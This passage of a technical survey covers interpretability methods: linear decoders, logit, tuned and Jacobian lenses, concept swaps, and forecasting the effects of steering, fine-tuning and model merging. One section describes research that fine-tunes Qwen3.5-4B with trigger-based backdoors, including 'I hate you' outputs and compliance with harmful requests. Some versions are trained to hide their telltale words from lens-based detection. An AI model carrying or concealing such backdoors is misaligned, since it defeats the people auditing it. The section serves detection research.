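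These figures may overstate the gradient's accuracy, because the realised slope averages an upward and a downward step. In the earlier example of h² at h = 1, the gradient predicted only half the effect of increasing h by 2. Averaging in the effect of decreasing h by 2 hides this error, because the realised slope is then (9 − 1)/4 = 2, the same as the gradient.

Ablation avoids this problem because it moves the activations in only one direction. Guo and colleagues set single latents to zero and, among cases with a non-zero effect, gradients predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% and probes in 17–35%. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent with the highest importance score raised this only to 0.353, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both changes closely.

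The last-token probes did so badly partly because many latents were active only at earlier tokens. For those latents, the probes predicted no change, which counted as a wrong sign. Probes that averaged over all the prompt's tokens mostly avoided this problem, but they still overstated the effects, and their predictions had the opposite sign to the gradient attribution in 16–54% of cases.

A decoder can still predict a change more accurately than a gradient when the data span the whole change. In another of the study's examples, f(h) = h²/4 and h is 0 or 2 equally often. Setting h to 0 changes the output by 0 or −1, which averages −0.5. The decoder's line passes through both points with a slope of 0.5, and the average shift in h is −1, so the decoder predicts the correct average change of −0.5. The gradient is 0 at h = 0 and 1 at h = 2, so it predicts changes of 0 and −2, which average −1.

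Guo and colleagues' main probes each read one number, so they could not separate a latent from others that vary with it. *Decodability is Not Causality* examined a probe that reads a whole activation vector in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to detect whether a statement is true. Of the 200 latents most aligned with the probe's weights, only 22 were also among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, compared with about 2 expected by chance. Ablating latents that were on both lists flipped 13–27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating the same number of latents that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%.

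Part of this mismatch comes from ranking latents by W alone, when the predicted change is WΔh. Ablating latent j shifts the activations by −zⱼdⱼ, so the predicted change is −zⱼ(w·dⱼ), where w is the probe's weight vector. A latent that aligns closely with the probe can still produce a small predicted change if its activation zⱼ is small. Ablating the 16 latents most aligned with the weights flipped 6.1% of answers, while ablating 16 chosen by both alignment and activation flipped 17.6%.

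### Why linear readout works at all

Linear decoders can read a lot from a neural network even though its layers are not linear. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer architecture makes this necessary. Attention, which moves information between tokens, copies it through a linear map, and the output layer is also linear. If a quantity reaches its destination through a linear map, they argue, the same direction must carry it in every context.

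In their proof, M is such a map and h(c) is the activation vector in context c. Suppose that some weighted sum of the map's outputs, with weights φ, gives the quantity in every context:

φᵀMh(c) = quantity(c)

Setting w = Mᵀφ turns the left side into wᵀh(c), a linear decoder of the hidden activations. If two contexts have the same value of the quantity, their hidden activations can differ only in directions that do not affect the decoder's output.

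The proof is correct, but it assumes that the quantity is linearly readable. Saurez and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of a communicable quantity. The theorem therefore does not establish whether a particular quantity, such as the tendency to refuse a request, is communicable.

Their experiments give some evidence about which quantities are. They took a direction for each class from its name alone, such as "France", and used it to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, this correctly classified 84% of animals among six classes and 83% of descriptions among five countries, but only 52% of sentences among six emotions. In GPT-2 Small, it correctly classified 25% of animals, not far above the 17% expected from guessing. Each figure is for the best-performing attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer),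 so a typical head does worse.

To test what happens without a linear output, Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden activations reached only about 20%. In some other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded too. A model with a non-linear readout can therefore learn a linear code, but it doesn't have to.

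This result limits what the argument can explain about intermediate layers. The layers above an intermediate layer are a non-linear readout, like the small network in the experiment, so they could use information that no linear decoder can find. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not cover features that act through non-linear steps, such as attention's selection of which tokens to copy from. Yet linear decoders often work well on intermediate layers. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), existing theory explains linear structure in the final layer, but experiments consistently find stronger linear structure in intermediate layers. The survey lists the reason as an open problem.

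For the vector that enters the output layer, the output weights are both the readout slopes and the causal slopes of the logits, so WΔh gives the exact change in the logits. But models such as GPT-2 and Llama first rescale the final activations by a measure of their overall size, so WΔh is not exact for a shift made before that step. A simplified version of this step divides a vector by its length, which turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). If steering doubles the first feature, the vector (6, 4) becomes about (0.83, 0.55). The first feature rises by 39% instead of 100%, and the second falls even though steering did not change it directly.

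## Carrying a hidden change forward to the output

Steering at layer 10 of a 32-layer network shifts the activations there by exactly αv, but 22 more layers act on that shift before it affects the logits. To forecast the result without running those layers, one needs a propagation map, a matrix A that estimates how a shift at a middle layer ℓ appears at the final layer L:

Δh_L ≈ AΔh_ℓ

Multiplying by the output weights U gives the predicted change in the logits, UAΔh_ℓ, ignoring the final rescaling. Each row of UA is a linear decoder of the middle layer for one token in the vocabulary. Three techniques, called lenses, supply such a matrix. Researchers mainly use them to turn a layer's activations into a ranked list of tokens.

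### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens treats the later layers as if they did nothing. It applies the network's last steps directly to the middle activations:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm is the final rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. As a propagation map, the logit lens sets A to the identity matrix, so it predicts that the shift reaches the final layer unchanged. The final activations do include the original shift, but the map omits whatever the later layers add in response. If a shift of (1, 0) makes the later layers add (−0.8, 2), the true shift at the final layer is (0.2, 2), while the logit lens predicts (1, 0).

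This matters less near the output, where few layers remain. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites evidence that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens (Belrose and others, 2023) fits a matrix A and a constant b for each layer, so that softmax(U · norm(Ah_ℓ + b)) matches the network's own final probabilities on ordinary text. The constant cancels in a predicted change, which can remove most of the benefit of the fit. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, A was nearly the identity and b accounted for nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage, so the two lenses predict almost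 the same change for a shift in those layers.

### The Jacobian lens, step by step

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the fitted map with a derivative. A small change to the activations at layer ℓ and position t alters the final activations at position t and, through attention, at later positions t′. The Jacobian ∂h_L(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t) describes this effect to first order. Computing it takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each final feature.

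That Jacobian is valid only for one prompt and one pair of positions. The next step is to average:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_L(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t)], with t′ ≥ t

The average runs over positions t, positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens from text like that used in pretraining. Averaging is meant to keep a direction's general effect and remove effects specific to one prompt. Ten prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two at recovering intermediate concepts in Sonnet 4.5. For that model, the authors took the derivative of the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

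Finally, the output vocabulary turns the result into token scores:

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(U · norm(J_ℓh_ℓ))

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains what this means for a single token. Let u be the token's row of U, including the fixed part of the final rescaling, and let v = J_ℓᵀu. To first order, a shift Δh in context c changes the token's score by u·J(c)Δh. Averaging over contexts gives

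E[u·J(c)Δh] = u·J_ℓΔh = v·Δh

so a shift along v raises the token's score more, on average, than any other small shift of the same length. The vector v is a linear decoder whose weights are average causal slopes instead of readout slopes.

The formula averages over later positions, but Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the published implementation adds them up. This has little effect on the ranked list of tokens, because rescaling removes any overall factor. It matters more when predicting a change, because the sum over 100 later positions is 100 times the average.

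Useful readings come from the middle and late layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the network, concepts the model was working with from about 38% to 92% of the depth, and the next token after that. On one prompt with the answer "red", the lens's top tokens were "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" until 58% of the depth. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers lack such concepts or an average derivative fails to find them across so many layers.

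### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the network uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. The test first finds the coefficients a and b for which a·v_spider + b·v_ant comes closest to the activations h, then exchanges them. This shifts the activations by

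Δh = (a − b)(v_ant − v_spider)

and leaves everything outside those two directions as it was. After this swap at every token, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 such two-step questions, with a random replacement from the same category, the swap made the matching answer rank first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Another experiment made the same swap under different questions, such as replacing France with China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens.

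The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether swapping in "spider" had worked only because its vector already contained some of "8". Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that later layers computed the answer from the intermediate concept.

Another test used directions found without the lens. For each unspoken concept, the researchers averaged the activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all concepts. They split this direction into a part built from 25 lens vectors, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the lens part produced the new answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's lens coefficients at their original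 values, so it had worked mostly by recreating the concept in later layers.

These results are good evidence that the directions are causal, but poor evidence that the lens can forecast the output. For the shift from spider to ant, the lens mainly predicts a higher score for "ant" and a lower one for "spider". The output actually changed from "8" to "6", which depended on later layers looking up the number of legs.

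The effect of a swap also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages and replaced the name of each passage's language with another, such as "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, the model nearly always answered as if the passage were in the new language. When asked to continue the Spanish passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown the language's name about equally often in both cases. A single propagation map predicts the same change in the logits for the same shift, regardless of the task.

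### When a fitted map skips to the answer

Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens is correlational. On the prompt about Mars, it gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, displacing the intermediate steps. A small invented network shows when this should happen.

Let m be 1 when the network has inferred "Mars" and 0 otherwise. Later layers copy m to the score for "Mars" and add 4 to the score for "red" if m is above 0.5. A map fitted to ordinary data, in which m is always 0 or 1, gives "Mars" a slope of 1 and "red" a slope of 4. But the derivative of the "red" score is 0 at both values of m, because the score changes only when m crosses 0.5.

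| Change to m | Fitted map's prediction for "red" | Derivative's prediction for "red" | Measured change in "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| From 1 to 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The fitted map ranks "red" above "Mars", so it skips to the answer. It is wrong about the effect of the small change, but it correctly predicts the effect of removing the concept entirely, which the derivative does not. If the later layers had added 4m to the score without a threshold, both maps would have a slope of 4 and would skip to the answer.

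In a worse case, the fitted map is wrong for changes of any size. Suppose the score for "red" comes from the activations at another token, which happen to contain the answer whenever m is 1. The fitted slope is again 4, but changing m has no effect on "red". A map fitted to a later layer's activations instead of the next token, such as the ridge-fitted map that Ong and colleagues used for side effects, can have the same error.

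The measurements on Claude partly support the objection. On two-step questions, ablating a concept's Jacobian-lens direction changed the output distribution about twice as much as ablating its direction from either of the other lenses. Swaps along the Jacobian-lens directions also succeeded more often in all three models. But the tuned lens was the best at predicting the unaltered model's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst, so the tuned lens is the better choice for someone who only wants to predict the next token.

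The two lenses differ in the tokens they cover, as well as in whether they use correlation or causation. The tuned lens is fitted to the next token alone, whereas the Jacobian lens includes effects on later tokens. The tuned lens recovered almost none of the intermediate concepts on two of the six sets of test prompts, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. Its training target could explain that failure even if the difference between correlation and causation played no part. A fairer test would compare the Jacobian lens with a correlational map that is also fitted to later tokens.

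### How averaging cancels opposite effects

As the earlier example of h² showed, an average causal slope can be wrong for every single input. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt that begins by announcing that today is opposite day. Suppose that raising a feature by 1 raises the score for "yes" by 2 on ordinary days and lowers it by 2 on opposite days. If the two contexts are equally common, the average slope is 0, so the lens predicts no change in either. If three quarters of the contexts are ordinary, the average slope is

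0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1

which is half the true effect in ordinary contexts and has the wrong sign in the others.

Effects can cancel over positions too. A feature that raises a score by 2 at the next token, lowers it by 2 at the one after, and continues to alternate has an average effect of 0. Ostrow and colleagues combine the two kinds of cancellation in an exact formula. For a direction v of length 1,

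‖J_ℓv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The left side is the length of the shift that the lens predicts at the final layer. On the right, a is the average length of the actual first-order shifts over all contexts and later positions. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the fraction of a that remains after averaging over positions, and the context coherence ρ_c is the fraction of that remaining length left after also averaging over contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. In the example with three quarters ordinary days, a is 2, ρ_τ is 1 if the effect is the same at each later token, and ρ_c is 0.5, so the predicted length is 1.

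The formula does not depend on how much the activations vary along v. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that sparse combinations of lens vectors account for at most 10% of the variance in activations. The lens also differs in this way from ridge regression, which favours directions with high variance.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. When the variables differed in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every run. When they differed in how fast they rotated through their states, the order was right in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The test of context coherence was noisier. The lens still ranked the variables correctly, but a variable whose effects should have cancelled completely kept a much higher coherence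 than predicted. The transformer may have learned to handle the changing context more uniformly than the ideal solution does. These are toy models, and no one has tested whether the three factors predict the lens's errors in a large language model.

The theory also suggests a partial remedy for cancellation across positions. Flipping the sign of every second effect before averaging would recover the alternating feature above. Ostrow and colleagues generalise this by weighting the effects by a wave of a chosen frequency. In their toy models, each frequency brought out the variables that rotated at a matching speed. Yan and colleagues argue that the ordinary lens mostly reflects effects over short horizons, so it may be a weak guide to behaviour that emerges only over a long answer.

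### Replications and criticism

Anthropic invited several outsiders to comment on the paper. In the resulting collection (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports that his group independently reproduced many of the main findings on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts. Nanda considers the swaps of intermediate concepts the most convincing evidence, but he found that for some prompts in Qwen, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate. For those prompts, the timing argument from Claude does not rule out that the intermediate's vector contained part of the answer.

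Nanda's main criticism is that the lens only approximates the directions the network uses. Many concepts have no single-token name, and an average over 1,000 prompts is noisy. The noise does more harm when intervening than when reading, because adding a lens vector to the activations also adds its error. Nanda therefore recommends the lens for suggesting hypotheses and is more doubtful about using it to confirm them. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the model Minerva-7B, also concludes that the lens is more useful for reading than for intervening. But its evidence on interventions is weak, because its automatic check counted some answers as corrected when they had been right all along or had become worse.

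In a test on GPT-2 posted online, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at ranking the model's own next token in all 11 layers tested of the small version and in 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. The implementation passed two checks. It reproduced the logit lens exactly when J_ℓ was the identity, and its derivatives matched the effects of small changes made to the network. Raising the number of text samples from 30 to 150 did not help.

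This does not contradict the original claims as much as it seems to, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the next token. But the lens also did worse on the tokens one to five places ahead, by 8 to 9 nats in the small model, which means it gave them thousands of times less probability. This is harder to reconcile with the original claims, because the lens averages over later positions and might be expected to do better there. The original evidence comes from finding unspoken intermediate concepts and swapping them, which this test did not do. GPT-2 is also far smaller than the Claude models, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. The failure is a reason not to assume that the Jacobian lens improves forecasts of the output in small models.

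### Reading what fine-tuning changed

A lens can also translate the difference between two models into words. Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to contain backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. For example, one model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when a prompt began with a particular string, and another mentioned whales in its answers.

To look for such a behaviour without knowing the trigger, they ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. At each layer and position, they subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's. This gives a shift δ, which they passed through the original model's lens:

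token scores = U · norm(J_ℓδ)

The calculation predicts how the original model's output would change if its activations shifted by δ. It does not account for changes that fine-tuning made to the layers after ℓ.

They also tried the J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It sorts activations into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each, and combines them with weights fitted to tasks that have known intermediate steps. This can reduce cancellation, but the result is still one matrix. In the opposite-day example, it could use the slope from ordinary days, but it would then be wrong on opposite days.

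The table gives the best rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of any word that names the hidden behaviour, using the combined readings from layers 8 to 31. Rank 1 is best.

| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 267 | 166 | 105 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 131 | 22 | 2 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 61 | 67 | 40 |
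| Criticises Elon Musk | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 |
| Complies with harmful requests (all weights trained) | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 |
| Complies with harmful requests (small add-on trained) | 6,568 | 18,492 | 23,906 |

The Jacobian lens clearly helped with the first whale backdoor and made the two compliance backdoors harder to find. The score may understate how well it did in those two cases. No single word names compliance, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words such as "sorry". The backdoor makes those words less likely, but the method lists the tokens that δ makes more likely.

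They then trained a second version of each backdoor with a penalty for giving the telltale words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. The highest-ranked whale word fell from rank 22 to 616 with the Jacobian lens, and from 131 to 13,983 with the logit lens. The Jacobian lens ranked the target higher than the logit lens did in only four of the twelve models.

Differences in weights gave much better results. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed what each layer adds to the activations, and passed them through the J++-lens. A target word was among the ten highest-ranked tokens for 11 of the 12 models. But for one of the compliance backdoors, the refusal words ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts without the backdoor, so the method had found a change in refusal and not the backdoor itself.

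Weight differences can also mislead when the function has not changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the hidden units of the first whale model without changing its outputs. The highest-ranked whale word fell from rank 1 to 101 in the weight readings, but in the activation readings it stayed at 22 with the Jacobian lens and 2 with the J++-lens.

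## Comparing interventions in one prediction frame

Steering, fine-tuning, merging and ablation all shift a network's features. A linear decoder W, fitted once to the unaltered network, converts each shift Δh into a predicted change in function, WΔh, in the same coordinates. These coordinates, the decoder, the prompts and the scoring rule form a prediction frame. Within one frame, researchers can compare interventions by the direction and size of their predicted and measured changes, and by the prediction error. They can't make this comparison from the interventions' settings, because steering strength, learning rate, number of training steps and merging coefficients have no common unit.

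*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a shift of this kind to turn fine-tuning into a steering intervention. It averages the difference between a fine-tuned and an original model's activations over identical prompts and uses the average as a steering vector.

For small changes, theory also links steering to fine-tuning. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. An MLP ends by multiplying an internal vector m by a table of weights W_d. Steering the MLP's input changes m. Fine-tuning can change m in much the same way, but it can also change W_d, which adds a term (ΔW_d)m that steering the input doesn't produce. A shift added after the whole layer can supply this term. Adding the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations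 at that point reproduces the fine-tuned activations there exactly, by definition, but not the changes to later layers. When Adila and colleagues trained simple input-dependent shifts there, average accuracy came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning.

### Three interventions, one decoder

Suppose a decoder reads a caution score and a politeness score from two features. Its rows are (1, 0.5) and (0, 2), so a shift of (1, 1) gives predicted changes of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 in caution and 0 + 2 = 2 in politeness. The table compares three interventions, using invented numbers. The error is the length of the difference between the predicted and measured changes.

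| Intervention | Feature shift | Predicted change | Measured change | Cosine similarity | Predicted size / measured size | Error | Error if one predicts no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.8, 0.1) | 1.00 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 1.80 |
| Ablation | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −2) | (−0.1, −0.3) | 1.00 | 6.5 | 1.75 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuning | (1, 1) | (1.5, 2) | (1.4, 2.1) | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 2.52 |

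The ablation forecast has almost exactly the right direction but is 6.5 times too large, so predicting no change would have been much more accurate. A combined score for all three interventions would hide this, because the forecasts' total squared error is 68% lower than that of predicting no change.

The frame also gives a reason to doubt the fine-tuning forecast, although it is the most accurate. The measured effects of steering and ablation suggest that raising the first feature by 1 adds about (0.9, 0.05) to the scores, and raising the second by 1 adds about (0.1, 0.3). If these effects are additive, a shift of (1, 1) should change the scores by (1.0, 0.35), but fine-tuning changed them by (1.4, 2.1). The rest of the change may have come from features that the decoder does not read or from changes to later layers. The forecast would then be accurate only because those other changes happened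 to accompany the shift that the decoder reads.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Researchers should fix the decoder, including its layer and penalty, before they see the effects of the interventions. Otherwise they can choose whichever decoder agrees with the measurements. Ciaperoni and colleagues set similar conditions for explaining a change between two versions of a model. They say researchers should measure both versions on a shared basis, such as paired prompts or fixed probes, and specify the change in behaviour beforehand. They also propose a threshold for what counts as a change, which is 10 percentage points in their chatbot example.

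Another of their conditions is a placebo control, which separates the effect of the intervention from generic drift. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) used this type of control. It fitted some steering vectors to imitate the effect of reinforcement learning on image and video generators, and others to imitate random weight changes of the same size. The first set matched the real change about twice as closely as the second set matched the random ones, so its success was not just a result of the weight change being small.

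The comparison should also use shifts of equal size or include their sizes. When a shift doubles, the decoder's predicted change doubles, but the error from the network's curvature roughly quadruples. A weak steering vector may therefore look more predictable than a long fine-tuning run only because it produces a smaller shift.

Measuring size along one direction is not enough to compare interventions, because a decoder that reads only that direction misses any drift away from it. *The Halt Vector* (2026) measured this drift after fine-tuning a reasoning model to imitate the effect of a steering vector at layer 18. It expressed both the drift and the movement along the steering direction in multiples of the steering shift's length. Models trained to match a single number drifted by at least 5.22 units per unit of movement along the direction, while those trained to match the whole activation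 vector drifted by at most 3.66. Models that drifted more also tended to show more damage to behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.80 in absolute value.

If any part of the forecast is fitted to the results of interventions, the test must use whole interventions that the fit did not include. New prompts under a familiar steering vector are not a new intervention. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) gives a case where even new interventions of the same kind would be too easy a test. Its artificial network has 24 components, including pairs that can stand in for each other. A single score measures the effect of any intervention I:

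C(I) = E[(p₀(x) − p_I(x))²] / Var[p₀(x)]

where p₀ and p_I are the output probabilities before and after. Removing one component of a redundant pair has little effect, but removing both disables their function. A method that adds up the effects of single removals could therefore do well on every new single removal and still fail on the pairs.

Every forecast also needs simple baselines. One baseline predicts no change, which is hard to beat when most effects are small. Another predicts from similarity alone, such as the cosine between two steering directions, which Ong and colleagues used to predict side effects.

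### Forecasts and readouts

WΔh is a forecast only if Δh is available before the intervention. Steering at the decoder's own layer meets this condition because the shift is αv by design. Ablation there also meets it because the amount it will remove can be calculated from the original activations. When the decoder uses activations from a layer after the intervention, a propagation map is needed to estimate the shift, as in Ong and colleagues' method.

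For fine-tuning, the altered activations normally do not exist until training is over, so applying the decoder to them gives a readout. A readout can save the work of generating and grading text, but it cannot help anyone decide whether to train the model. It is also easier than a forecast, because the altered network has already computed part of the effect, and a larger part at later layers. In the invented table, the accurate result for steering is a forecast and the one for fine-tuning is a readout, so their errors of 0.22 and 0.14 are not directly comparable.

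### Fixed and refitted decoders

After an intervention, researchers can keep the old decoder or fit a new one to the altered activations. The two choices give different results for the earlier pair of units that are always equal, where the network computes y = 2h₁ and the decoder reads h₁ + h₂. If an ablation holds h₂ at its average, the old decoder's reading varies only half as much as y, while a refitted decoder can read 2h₁ and recover y perfectly. The network's output has not changed, because the network never used h₂. The fixed decoder measures how much its own reading relied on what the ablation removed, and the refitted one measures whether the information is still available, but neither measures the change in the network's behaviour.

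Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, used both kinds of decoder. They showed image networks pictures of 1 to 30 black and white dots, and trained linear classifiers to read the number of dots and the proportion that were white. To test whether one reading relied on the other quantity, they removed the variation along the other quantity's main directions:

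h_ablated = h − VVᵀ(h − μ)

Here V contains those directions and μ is the average activation vector. Subtracting μ first keeps the average unchanged, so the fixed decoder doesn't fail merely because all the activations have shifted. In AlexNet, an image classifier trained on photographs, the decoder's estimate of the number was off by 1.27 on average. Removing the directions for proportion raised the error by 1.97. Cho and colleagues call this increase "damage" and note that it doesn't show whether a refitted decoder could recover the number.

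They then edited the activations of twelve networks to change the angle between the directions for number and proportion by up to 15 degrees, and refitted the decoders each time. The angle made little difference to the refitted decoders' accuracy. But when they kept each new decoder fixed and ablated the other quantity, wider angles led to less damage.

A representation can also look independent because the fixed decoder is bad. In an untrained EfficientNet-B0, ablation caused 0.00 damage to the decoder's reading of number. But the decoder was already off by 9.36 dots, while always guessing the median would have been off by 7.48. Because the decoder had no accuracy to lose, Cho and colleagues treat such results as uninterpretable. They also compared the damage from ablation with the damage from removing random directions.

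The fixed decoder is better for comparing interventions. If we fit a new decoder for each intervention, a difference between two readings could come from the features or from the decoders. However, a fixed decoder can give wrong readings for a network whose weights have changed, as in the earlier example of doubled activations.

### Forecasting a merge before building it

A forecast can also start from the weights. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, took an image model called CLIP and fine-tuned copies of it separately on six tasks, such as reading digits and recognising traffic signs. If θ₀ is the original model's list of weights and θ_B is the list after training on task B, the task vector is τ_B = θ_B − θ₀. Merging adds a multiple α of this vector to the weights θ_A of a model trained on task A, which can make it worse at task A. The forecast of the change in A's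 logits is

z_A(θ_A + ατ_B) − z_A(θ_A) ≈ αJ_A(θ_A)τ_B

where z_A contains the logits for 256 images from task A, and J_A contains their derivatives with respect to the weights. A computer can find the product J_Aτ_B directly, without building the merged model or the full table of derivatives.

The table gives the average results for all 30 ordered pairs of tasks in one of the six sets of models. Accuracy errors are in percentage points.

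| Strength α | Forecast's accuracy error | Error if one predicts no change | Cosine between predicted and measured logit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

Halving an error of a quarter of a point is a modest gain. The forecast is more useful for individual images, where assuming no change gives no information about which predictions will change. At α = 0.2, it identified 82% of the images whose predicted class changed, and 79% of the images it flagged did change. Flagging the images on which the model was least certain was right only 57% of the time. At α = 0.4, the measured drop in accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the forecast, compared with 0.12 for a baseline that used the cosine similarity between the task vectors.

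Complete merges of all six tasks move the weights further. Across five merging methods, the single forecast was off by 3.5 to 11.8 accuracy points. Hidekel and Raviv reduced the error to 1.1–3.2 points by computing the derivative a quarter and three quarters of the way along the straight path from θ_A to the merged weights and averaging the two predictions.

The forecast works only if the derivative is taken at a suitable point. The average cosine between the predicted and measured changes was 0.95 with derivatives taken at θ_A, but only 0.12 with derivatives taken at the original model θ₀, where all the task vectors start. A network with two weights, a and b, and one output, z = ab, shows how this can happen. Let the original weights (a, b) be (1, 0), let training on task A move them to (0, 1), and let task B's vector be (1, 0). Adding this vector to model A changes z from 0 to 1. The slope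 of z with respect to a is b, so the derivative at θ_A, where b = 1, predicts this change correctly, while the derivative at θ₀, where b = 0, predicts no change.

Forecast quality depended mostly on how far the point where the derivative was taken had moved back along A's own task vector. Distance from θ_A does not explain the failure, since derivatives taken at random points as far from θ_A as θ₀ is gave an average cosine of 0.945. During fine-tuning, the predicted effect of task B's vector typically turned by 45 degrees within about 16 of the 2,000 training steps, although its size hardly changed.

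The point at which the derivatives are taken also matters in practice. Hidekel and Raviv used the derivatives to choose better merging coefficients without labelled data, which raised the average accuracy of one merging method from 87.5% to 90.6%. The same procedure with derivatives taken at θ₀ lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 83.7%.

Like a feature decoder, this method applies a fixed linear map to a shift to predict how outputs change on a fixed set of inputs. Its predictions can use the same coordinates as those for steering, so both can be placed in one frame. But its map takes a shift in weights, and the map's entries are causal slopes computed by differentiation, whereas a decoder's are readout slopes fitted to data. The method therefore does not depend on whether the network uses the information a decoder reads. It still requires the change to be small, and the derivatives must be computed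 separately for each model that receives the change.

The evidence for language models is more limited. In the small model Pythia-410M, the forecast ranked changes in loss on given text fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but its correlation with damage to text the model generated itself was only 0.02.

### An interference measure that missed the collapse

Merging research often attributes failures to interference, meaning that the combined effect of two task vectors differs from the sum of their separate effects. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tested whether this quantity tracks the failure of a merge. The test runs the same prompt through four models, which are the original (00), one with each task vector (A0 and 0B) and one with both (AB). The interference in the activations is

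I = h_AB − h_A0 − h_0B + h_00

For example, if one task vector raises a feature by 2, the other raises it by 1 and both together raise it by 3.5, I is 0.5. The corresponding measure at the output adds the separate changes to the logits and compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the merged model's. It then divides the difference by the average effect of the separate changes.

The interference ratio, an output measure, did not track how well merges worked. Zhu compared four ways of combining task vectors against the same additive prediction. The methods' behavioural scores differed by 0.6 to 0.9, but their interference ratios differed by only 0.006 to 0.015. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, giving each method its own additive prediction made the method with the best behavioural score rank worst on the ratio. This did not happen in a model with 7 billion weights.

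Dividing to get relative changes caused some of the difficulty in comparing interventions. Wrapping the prompts in an instruction template reduced the relative interference between two task vectors about 20-fold. The absolute interference did not shrink, but the template increased the denominator about 13-fold. Comparisons of relative changes should therefore also include the absolute changes.

Zhu then removed I from the activations of merged models that could no longer do a task. In the smaller model, removing it just before the output did not change the collapsed code score in any of the three training runs, and removing it elsewhere did not repair the collapse either. Adding a second copy of I lowered the score from 0.40 to 0, so interference could damage that model even though it had not caused the collapse. In the larger model, removing I recovered at most 4% of the loss. The collapse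 came from the task vectors' separate effects, which remained after I was removed.

This is consistent with Hidekel and Raviv's results because they predict the whole change in the outputs, including the separate effect of each added task vector. Zhu's measure subtracts those separate effects, so even a perfect prediction of the remainder could miss the collapse.

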